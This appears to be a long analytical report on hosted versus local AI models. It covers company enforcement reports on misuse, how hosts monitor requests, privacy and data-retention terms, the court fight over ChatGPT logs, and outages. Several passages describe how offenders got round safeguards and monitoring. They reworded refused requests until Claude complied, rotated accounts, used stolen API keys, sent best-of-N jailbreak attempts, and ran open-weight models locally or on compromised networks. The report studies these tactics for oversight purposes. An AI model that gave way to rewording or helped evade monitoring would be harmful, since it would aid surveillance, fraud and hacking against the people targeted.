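Capability, speed and setup effort mostly push people toward hosted models. Price pushes both ways and can change quickly. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026) reports that under the coding assistant Copilot's new terms from June 1, 2026, the multiplier on each Claude Opus request rose from 3 to 27 for subscribers who kept per-request billing. The article comes from someone who works on a tool for running local models and openly has a stake in the argument that people should return to them. Changes to what a subscription covers, like Anthropic's in April 2026, can have a similar effect. So can the withdrawal of a model. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House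 Clampdown*, developers told Palazzolo that they had built applications on Claude Fable 5 before it was withdrawn.

The categories of reasons overlap, especially when a computer has too little memory. A programmer whose local model loses track of a large project may blame the model's ability. But the same computer could hold a longer context or a better model if it had more memory, so price is also part of the problem. Someone else might get the existing model to work by giving it smaller files, which takes more effort. These accounts therefore don't neatly separate capability from convenience as reasons for choosing hosted models.

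These accounts suggest that many people move individual tasks instead of switching completely. Some Hacker News commenters had canceled Claude for personal projects but still used hosted models at work. Böckeler uses a large model to plan and a local one to carry out the plan. A Reddit member kept sensitive questions on a local model and sent ChatGPT the unimportant ones. A host's misuse monitoring covers only the requests that such a user is willing to let a company see.

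## Enforcement reports and what misuse monitoring can see

Offenders divide their work between models too, and a host sees only the requests that reach its servers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught using AI for spying, fraud, propaganda or hacking. These reports are the best public evidence of what misuse monitoring finds. They also help test the argument that strong hosted models are useful because they attract offenders to services where a company can watch and stop them.

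### How a host monitors use

Monitoring at a large host works roughly as follows:

1. The host collects account data, such as how customers pay, where they connect from and which phone numbers they register. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, for example, so Iranian state propagandists had to use foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location.
2. Automated classifiers check prompts and replies for signs of harmful use. The model may also refuse a request because of its training.
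3. Software and investigators look for patterns across requests and accounts. An honest campaign might ask for 50 posts praising a politician. It is less likely to send the same template day after day and ask each time for posts that look like the work of unconnected citizens.
4. People review the flagged activity and compare it with public information to work out who is responsible.
5. The host acts. It can block a reply, ban the accounts, warn other companies or refer the case to the authorities. It then adjusts its classifiers to catch similar activity.

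Hosts find cases of misuse through people and outside sources as well as their own software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists its enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources.

Human review is necessary because offenders are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a host's million customers are offenders, and that a classifier flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 offenders and about 1,000 other customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to innocent people, such as security researchers or a lawyer preparing a hacker's defense. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to identify the offenders, so innocent customers lose some privacy.

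Third-party hosts of open-weight models have the same account data and power to cut a customer off, but they often have less text to review under their retention terms. Under Together AI's default settings for new customers, for example, an investigator could notice a sudden jump in volume but could not read the past prompts. A host could still screen prompts as they arrive without storing them, but its retention terms do not show whether it does.

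Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all develop closed models of their own, so their reports are weak evidence of how well third-party hosts monitor use.

### What the reports document

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

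Several hackers did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. People linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media.

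The influence operations mostly had less effect. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to category six. One case was in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. Model hosts have an advantage in monitoring these operations because they may see one while someone is still planning it, whereas social media companies usually see it only after the posts are circulating.

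The table shows how much the cases differ.

| Operation | Accounts | How Anthropic found it | Before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda, Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from outside researchers | Daily broadcasts |
| Fake political news, Bangladesh | 29 | Own investigation | At least 300 false stories; matching videos on several platforms |
| Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Posts reached no real audience |
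| Surveillance tools, Iran | 16 | Not stated | Tools in use |
| Commercial profiling of social media users, Iran and the Gulf | 1 | Not stated | Pilot stage; no sign of use against real targets |
| National phone surveillance, Mali | 1 | Not stated | System built and deployed |

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations through its own investigations or detection systems and learned of the other two from outside tips. One of those two, the radio operation, reached the highest category of any that Anthropic rated, so the company's monitoring did not reliably find the most successful operations first.

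The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of offenders. Anthropic reports how many accounts were used in eight of the nine influence operations, and the total is 41. One person in Bangladesh used 29 of those accounts, rotating through them to avoid limits and detection.

Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that offenders were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic included only those banned accounts for which it had enough detail to study the offenders' techniques. This selection probably favors long and ambitious operations, since someone banned after two prompts would have left little to analyze.

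Seven of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams or covert influence. The company's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes offenders who mostly added AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors.

Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins at other organizations. According to CyberInsider, Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 drew on incident response by its subsidiary Mandiant, its tracking of hacking groups, and its own platforms' defenses. Google can therefore find AI misuse that no host has noticed, if a victim notices the attack.

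### Building with a hosted model and running on a local one

The Malian case shows that a ban can achieve little once an offender has finished with the hosted model. A Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

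The finished system runs on the user's own premises with local models. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's use of Claude for design and programming. The system kept running because it did not need Claude to operate.

Böckeler, the Thoughtworks engineer, divides her coding in a similar way. Building a national surveillance platform is a long agentic task, where the best hosted models have their largest advantage. Summarizing one person's records is a shorter job that a local model may do well enough. The consultant had a strong reason to use a hosted model to build the platform and much less reason to use one afterward. Anthropic does not explain why local models were chosen, but an intelligence service would have an obvious motive to keep its files away from a foreign company.

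This arrangement limits the time in which a host's monitoring can help. Anthropic could have prevented the system only by catching the consultant early, when the requests may have looked like requests for ordinary telecommunications software. In another surveillance case, involving Iranian units, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many requests for the underlying tools.

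### Why offenders use monitored hosts

Some good evidence supports the argument that strong hosted models draw offenders to services where they can be detected. The Russian espionage group used Claude for tasks ranging from researching its targets to handling stolen data, even though it could have used open-weight models and a state agency could surely afford the hardware.

Other offenders put a lot of effort into getting the same access. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days but never got the model. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes professional services that give offenders anonymous access to premium models. Some of that access is stolen. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026)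 reports on underground markets for stolen access and on victims who received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Apart from the model's quality, stolen access appeals to offenders because it is free and the account data point to somebody else. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. The host could check the content of all these requests, but its records linked them to innocent customers. An offender can therefore use a monitored host and still be hard to identify.

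Capability does not explain every case either. The Kenyan user asked Claude for political posts in batches of 50, and the Bangladeshi user asked for false headlines simple enough for "village people". In the Stanford tests, an open-weight model that runs on a large desktop computer matched the best closed model on ordinary chat. Either user could probably have done this work with a local model and avoided monitoring. They may have chosen Claude out of convenience or habit, as many honest users do. If so, monitoring will keep catching people like them even if the capability gap closes.

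A fraud aimed at Claude customers also suggests that people do not choose a model only for its ability. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers claimed to sell discounted access to Claude, but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The scheme depended on the appeal of the Claude name and on at least some buyers not noticing the substitution. Anthropic does not say how many noticed.

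One case of distillation was the only misuse Anthropic found of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. All other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, less than three months before the reporting period ended, so offenders had little time to use it. Some may also have misused it without Anthropic noticing.

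### What the reports leave out

A host's report on offenders it has caught cannot show how many others use unmonitored models. If Anthropic caught 100 of the 200 offenders who use Claude, its report would describe 100 people using a leading hosted model, whether another 800 offenders ran models at home or none did. The cases show that some offenders accept the risk of monitoring, but not what proportion do.

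ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, making that assumption. If he is right, the published enforcement cases cover only a small part of hackers' AI use.

Google has found misuse that its own monitoring of Gemini could not have caught. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had prepared to attack a widely used administration tool through a flaw its makers did not know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code had features typical of AI writing, including an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini. Google worked with the tool's makers to disrupt the attack and may have prevented it. Google's evidence came from the criminals' code, which does not show whether the model was hosted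 or local, or whether any other company had seen the requests.

Offenders have also used open-weight models through a host. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers malicious software that queries AI models while it runs on a victim's computer. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* lists the Russian state group APT28 as one user of such software and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder as one of the models. APT28's software sent its requests to Qwen through Hugging Face's API.

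Hugging Face had a chance to intervene because the software used a hosted model instead of carrying its own. A host that recognized the requests could have revoked the key behind them, cutting off the model for every infected computer using that key. But the attackers could then have sent their requests to another host of the same weights.

Many offenses don't need the best models, and open-weight models are catching up with the hosted models in the published cases. Anthropic names only the families of models involved, not the versions, but in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on narrow cybersecurity tasks. An offender who needed a hosted model for such a task in February 2026 might not have needed one in June. Offenders running long attacks with many steps probably stayed on hosted models for longer, since GLM-5.2 did worse at those.

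### Evidence of displacement

Researchers can demonstrate displacement only if they know both that an offender moved to a less supervised model and that refusals, monitoring or a ban caused the move. Public cases usually provide evidence of only one.

The closest match is a Chinese-linked espionage group that Google calls UNC6508, which targets medical, academic and military research in North America. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The model ran on the victims' processors and sent no requests to an AI company, so the group avoided some of the monitoring by commercial services. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's finding that the group was still researching AI tools,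 "including using open models locally".

The group may not have been trying mainly to avoid monitoring, because it also got free computing power. Nothing in either account suggests that a hosted model had refused or banned it. Whatever its motive, the victims had to detect it instead of AI companies. Ticong advises research organizations to trace any unexplained processor use to a known project. A university could spot the intruders this way, but only if it noticed the extra load among its legitimate research computing.

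Other hackers combine both kinds of model. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's researchers found that attackers were using commercial and open-weight models to study vulnerabilities and develop malware. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that used frontier models together with locally hosted ones. The system attacked websites by exploiting flaws that software makers had just fixed, and Google believes no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. The victims included French media, entertainment and education sites.

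A company hosting one of the frontier models could have seen part of this operation, but how much would depend on how the hackers divided the work. If they sent harmless-looking code analysis to the hosted model and kept the attacks local, the host would have had little reason to act. The hackers may just as well have used local models only to save money on a system that ran continuously.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation. They often do so for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi user had it write image descriptions, probably to paste into another company's model. Even when every model in such an operation is hosted and monitored, each company sees only its own part, and companies may need to share information to recognize the whole operation.

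The Kenyan case is an example of such sharing. OpenAI told Anthropic about activity by an offender who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to the operation on Claude. If the same person was behind both, that person kept using monitored services even after enforcement by one host, and the two companies could compare what they saw.

Refusals did not always drive offenders away either. A user connected to Chinese security agencies asked Claude for a report on people the authorities wanted to control. Claude refused, but the user reworded the request and got a report naming ten private citizens. The operator of a network of fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. These users could easily stay, because persistence worked. Safeguards that are harder to get around might stop more of them, but might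 also persuade more to try an unsupervised model. Anthropic would not know if a user took a refused request to a local model while continuing to use Claude for everything else.

Downloads of "uncensored" models, which people have modified to refuse less, are a more indirect sign. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five uncensored models rigged to infect users' computers. The five had 2,428 downloads by November 27, and the three with "cyber" in their names accounted for 482 of those.

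These numbers show that people want such models, but they cover only five files, and one person can download a file several times. Even a complete count would not show how many people had come from a hosted model, or how many had criminal plans. Members of r/LocalLLaMA used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic roleplay, and a security professional might want one to study attacks.

Counting local-model servers that anyone can reach over the internet would have similar limits. Some owners leave these servers open by mistake, which lets strangers use them without an account. A scan could show how many servers respond and perhaps which models they offer, but not who was using them or whether a hosted service had banned those people. It would also miss private machines.

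Some capable offenders have used unmonitored models and benefited from avoiding oversight, but there is no good evidence yet that stricter monitoring has caused many offenders to leave hosted models.

### When better detection finds less misuse

Even without knowing how common displacement is, one can work out when it would matter. If nobody detects misuse outside monitored hosts, then:

share of all misuse detected = share on monitored hosts × detection rate on those hosts

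Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of misuse takes place on monitored hosts and that they detect half of it, or 40% of all misuse. The hosts then introduce stricter checks, which raise their detection rate to 70% but drive some offenders away, leaving only 50% of misuse on monitored hosts. They now detect 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, of all misuse. Each host's own figures would improve even though the share of all misuse detected fell.

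At the higher detection rate, monitored hosts would catch at least as much misuse as before as long as at least 57% of it stayed on them (0.4 ÷ 0.7). Stricter monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even if it drives away a fair number of offenders.

The calculation treats all misuse as equally harmful, so it may overstate the harm from displacement. Suppose that 10 of every 100 offenses are serious and need a leading hosted model, so 8 of them stay on monitored hosts after the change. If 42 of the other 90 also stay, the monitored share is still 50%, and the hosts still detect 35% of all misuse. But they now detect 56% of the serious offenses, up from 40%. The offenses that move out of their view are mainly minor, such as spam that a laptop model can write.

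This favorable result depends on the serious offenses being the ones that need a hosted model. The Malian system was an exception, since its builder needed Claude only to build it. UNC6508, a state-linked group with a record of long intrusions, did at least some of its work with an open-weight model.

Detection also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In the original example, if hosts detect 40% of misuse but half the harm in those cases happens before they act, bans prevent at most 20% of the harm. Offenders who return with new accounts or move to another model reduce that figure further. Acting sooner could therefore prevent as much harm as catching more people.

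Nobody has published reliable values for either part of the formula. Anthropic's 832 accounts are only the ones it detected, with no estimate of how many offenders it missed. Hosts could estimate their detection rate by having testers imitate offenders and counting how many they catch, although real offenders may behave differently. The monitored share is harder to measure. Investigators who respond to break-ins learn about attacks from victims rather than from AI companies, so they could record whether the attackers used a hosted model, a local one or both. Their records would give an estimate only for attacks that victims notice and that leave enough evidence to identify the model.

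## Privacy evidence from policies, court orders and system designs

A host has to process every customer's requests to find the few customers who misuse a model. A law firm that moves its contract from a laptop to a hosted model therefore depends on the host's promises about what data it stores, who may read that data and whether it trains on it. OpenAI's users learned in 2025 that a court can suspend such a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun offering businesses systems that limit what the hosts' staff can read, which also makes monitoring somewhat harder.

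### What leaves the user's machine

A person who pastes a contract into a chat window knows which text is leaving the computer. This is harder to know with an agent, because the user gives it access to an email account or a folder, and what it reads there depends on how the task goes. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps the user connects.

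Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* shows how much a host may collect from a personal account. Besides prompts and uploaded files, Google may, if the user grants access, receive call and message logs, contacts and screen contents from a phone. When Gemini operates a remote browser, the data can include screen captures and cookies containing the user's website login information.

Copies of the same text can also end up in several places. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file the user saved separately. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* adds that disconnecting an app stops future access but does not remove chats that already used the app's data. If a model calls another company's tool through the API, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives.

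Hosts also hold metadata, such as who sent a request and when. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose the region where it stores their text, but account, billing and usage records may still go elsewhere. These records can be revealing even without the text. For example, if a firm that handles company takeovers sends 400 long documents to a model on a Sunday night, an observer could guess that a deal is close.

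Hosted models have their largest advantage over local ones on long agentic tasks, which often need the most access to files and accounts. People who switch for those tasks will therefore tend to expose much more data than people who want a quick summary.

### Terms for personal and business accounts

Hosts usually give business customers stronger privacy terms than they give individuals. The table shows the default terms on the companies' websites. The five-year period for Claude comes from Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, which gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats.

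| Account | Date of terms | How long the host keeps the text | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | October and November 2026 | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI API | November 2026 | Up to 30 days in misuse logs; longer for some features | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude, personal | Autumn 2025 | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it; five years if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it |
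| Claude, business use of the strongest models | November 2026 | At least 30 days | Only with the customer's permission |
| Gemini, personal | July 2026 | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Yes, unless the user turns off Keep Activity |

All these retention periods have exceptions for legal duties or safety investigations. Under its terms for personal accounts, Google also keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and warns users not to enter anything confidential. It publishes separate terms for business, education and government customers of its Workspace service.

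People can still read a user's chats after the user opts out of training. When a user turns off Keep Activity, Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may read them to protect Google, its users or the public. If the user then sends feedback about a bad answer, Google may also collect the previous 24 hours of chats. OpenAI allows some staff and contractors to read personal chats to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters, and also to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

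Businesses can ask for zero data retention, under which the host does not store prompts or replies after answering. Anthropic warns that its version may not cover data that reaches other websites during a web search. MPG One's *Does Anthropic train on your data* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under such an agreement. It also reports that Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about ordinary API customers. On one page, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days, while on another it says it does not retain conversations by default, except for its strongest models.

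### The court dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even chats that users had asked the company to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*).

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection that the order broke its privacy commitments. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for a legal process. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* states that the duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep logs it had already saved under the order.

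The news organizations also wanted to read some of the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a partisan timeline, says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers.

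ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead. In early December she refused to reconsider her order because, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

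OpenAI has complied with that order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. The lawsuit was still ongoing at the end of October 2026, when OpenAI's timeline listed new briefs on whether copyright law permits training on published work.

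The preservation order affected people who had deleted their chats, while the sample of 20 million chats probably consisted mostly of ones that users had kept. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so chats deleted before about April 2025 were probably gone when Wang issued the order. But OpenAI could not honor later deletion requests on time, and users could not have known in advance when a court would intervene.

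The harm to users may have been small, because OpenAI masked personal details and the Times could read the logs only under tight controls. But masking protects distinctive conversations less well. For example, a description of an unusual supply contract could identify the two companies even without their names.

OpenAI is not the only host to face such demands. By its account, Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. Zero data retention protects users better than a promise to delete, because a host cannot hand over text it did not keep. If the law firm kept its records on a laptop, any order for them would go to the firm, which could contest it. Most ChatGPT users in the sample had no connection to the lawsuit and took no direct part in the argument about their chats.

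### Checking a server before sending it anything

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them. Summarizing a chat on Meta's ordinary servers would break that protection. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that avoids this by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Apple and Google have built similar private clouds.

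These systems rely on hardware attestation, which lets a user's device check what software a server is running. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its server software, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The server's processor computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip.
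3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, the phone sends nothing.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the protected environment can open it. The software inside produces the answer and then discards the text.

A matching fingerprint proves which software is running but not that the software is safe. Somebody still has to check the software and each update for flaws and for code that leaks text. The user must also trust the chip maker. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching equipment to a server's memory. A host has the physical access this kind of attack requires.

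Attestation also leaves some information unprotected. A host may still learn when a request arrived and roughly how long it was, and a model that searches the web has to send its query outside the protected system. In a group chat, one member's request may include other people's messages. Meta therefore lets people block AI features in their most sensitive chats.

### Removing sensitive text before sending it

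Users can also reduce what they send. OpenAI's Privacy Filter model finds names, dates, account numbers and other personal details in a text and replaces them with labels. In OpenAI's example, the filter replaces the names and launch date in a work email, but the email still shows that a company is planning a product launch in the second quarter. For the law firm, the prices and delivery terms in a contract could be more sensitive than the names. A filter protects text from the host only if it runs before the text leaves the firm's systems.

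Small error rates matter in long documents. Suppose a hypothetical contract contains 60 identifying details and a filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A single missed company name might identify the contract.

Another approach is to keep the whole document local and send the host only extracts, which reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in Narayan and colleagues' system. But the host still sees the extracts, and it may need a clause's exact wording to answer reliably.

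### Monitoring text that the host's staff cannot read

Zero data retention protects text from a host's staff and from later court orders, but it also removes the records investigators use to find misuse. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, because some attacks become visible only when classifiers can compare many requests.

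In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each version independently had a 99% chance of being blocked, an attacker who sent 300 would still have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A host could catch this by counting blocked requests, without storing any text. Counting would not reveal an espionage campaign in which every request looked harmless, because the safeguards would not have blocked any of them.

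The rule made some business customers choose between capability and privacy with the same host. They could keep zero data retention with older Claude models, or accept 30 days' retention to use Fable 5. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that the company's systems had flagged. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

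Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes an alternative for them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing.

| System | Where the text stays | What the host's staff can see | Who reviews the text behind an alert |
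|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or a partner cloud | Flagged conversations | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's with the customer's encryption keys | The type and severity of an alert | The customer |

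According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, when a classifier flags an interaction or OpenAI's system samples one, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and saves them in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index. The customer must not delete the records early, so a law firm using OpenAI's "zero retention" service can still end up holding prompts and replies for a month, and a court could order the firm to produce them.

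Both systems leave the investigating to the customer. This makes sense if someone has stolen the customer's API key, as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's misuse report did, because the customer is best placed to recognize traffic that isn't its own. It makes much less sense if the customer is the offender, because an alert would warn them and they could claim to be doing security research.

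False alarms are also harder to resolve. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 1,000 innocent customers along with 90 offenders. If the host's staff can see only the type and severity of each alert, they cannot tell these groups apart by reading the conversations. They would have to act on weak evidence or ask the customer for more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now provide staff to handle the alerts. A large bank has people to do this, but a small law firm may not.

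The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. He thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. He considers OpenAI's design feasible but difficult for outsiders to verify.

The hosts have also kept exceptions to their own limits on storing and reading customer data. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifiers flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. It may also withdraw zero retention for particular models and let staff read a customer's flagged text if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which protects honest businesses but could also alert an offender.

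These systems do not affect most individual users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, so offenders with ordinary subscriptions remain as visible as before. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, however, shows that in November 2026 eligible companies could temporarily use even Claude Fable 5.2 with zero retention while they waited for the new system. Anthropic still checked their requests as they arrived, but for them it had accepted the monitoring gap that its June rule was meant to close.

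Anthropic's Clio, announced in 2024, studies conversations in groups. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts might learn that many people use Claude to draft contracts without seeing any particular contract. Clio drops groups that are too small, because describing a few people's chats could identify those people.

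This protects individuals but makes Clio a poor way to find a lone offender, whose requests may be removed along with the small groups. It is better at finding coordinated activity, such as many accounts producing similar spam. To act on such a finding, the host has to trace the group back to particular accounts, which removes some of the privacy protection. Clio also needs access to the original conversations, so it does not protect them from a host that stores them.

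A host could combine these ideas by running its misuse classifiers inside an attested environment. Users could then check which monitoring software reads their requests and what it reports. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such designs can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

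If the host publishes its monitoring classifier, offenders can test their prompts against a copy until one passes. If the host keeps it secret, users cannot tell whether it flags only serious misuse or also, say, criticism of the host. An independent auditor could examine it in private, but users would then have to trust the auditor. Even a well-designed alert that quotes nothing, such as "possible biological weapons work", reveals something to the host about a customer's activities.

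### How local use can leak

Local use avoids this conflict only if the text stays on the user's machine. Local applications may send usage metadata, as Ollama does. A lawyer who picks one of Ollama's cloud models by mistake would send the contract to a server.

A local agent's tools can also reveal text. Suppose the agent reads the contract and searches the web for the supplier's name and "breach of contract". The search company learns that someone at the firm is interested in a dispute with that supplier, although it receives neither the document nor the summary. An agent connected to an online calendar or email account works with data that another company already holds.

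Some people set up a local model so they can reach it from other devices. If they leave the server open to the internet without a password, strangers can use the model, and a badly configured chat interface may also let them read saved conversations. Automatic backups can copy those conversations to a cloud service. A model file from an untrustworthy source may contain malware, as the rigged "uncensored" models on Hugging Face did.

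The firm can guard against most of these leaks by turning off web tools, limiting who can connect to the server and checking where the software saves its history. It can also test whether the model runs locally by disconnecting the computer from the network and seeing whether the model still answers, though an application could still send stored usage data once the connection returns.

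## Outages, withdrawn access and dependence on a few hosts

A model that runs on a laptop without a network connection keeps working when a host fails. A firm that relies on a hosted model depends on a company it does not control. The service can go down, intruders can break into the company's systems, and the company can end the firm's access, raise the price, or change or retire the model.

Any of these failures can affect many people at once. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, so a fault that affects 1% of them affects 12 million people. Estimates by Borri and colleagues imply that Google processed 46% to 64% of the world's tokens in spring 2026. The hosts also share suppliers, so one fault can take down several competing services.

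### Outages

Cloudflare, one such supplier, stores copies of websites in data centers around the world and delivers them to visitors from the nearest one. It serves about 20% of all websites. On November 18, 2025, its network failed for about five and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists Shopify and New Jersey's public transportation website among the other services that had trouble. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), ruled out an attack and traced the failure to a change in a database's permissions. A fault like this can stop people from reaching a model that is working normally.

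On September 3, 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had outages on the same morning. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, lost service at a data center in Memphis. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error. Kapoor's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (2026) reported at the time that the complaint-tracking site Downdetector had received more than 43,000 reports about ChatGPT. That is about one report for every 28,000 weekly users, but most people don't report an outage, so the count is a poor measure of how many it affected.

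| Date | What failed | How long | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare, and with it ChatGPT, Sora and Claude | About 5.5 hours | Change to database permissions |
| April 28, 2026 | Six Claude products, including the API | 78 minutes | Not stated |
| September 3, 2026 | Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | Outage at the Memphis data center |
| September 3, 2026 | Claude's website, API and coding tool | At least 1.5 hours | Infrastructure problem |
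| September 3, 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 34 minutes, then a further period of errors | Routing error |
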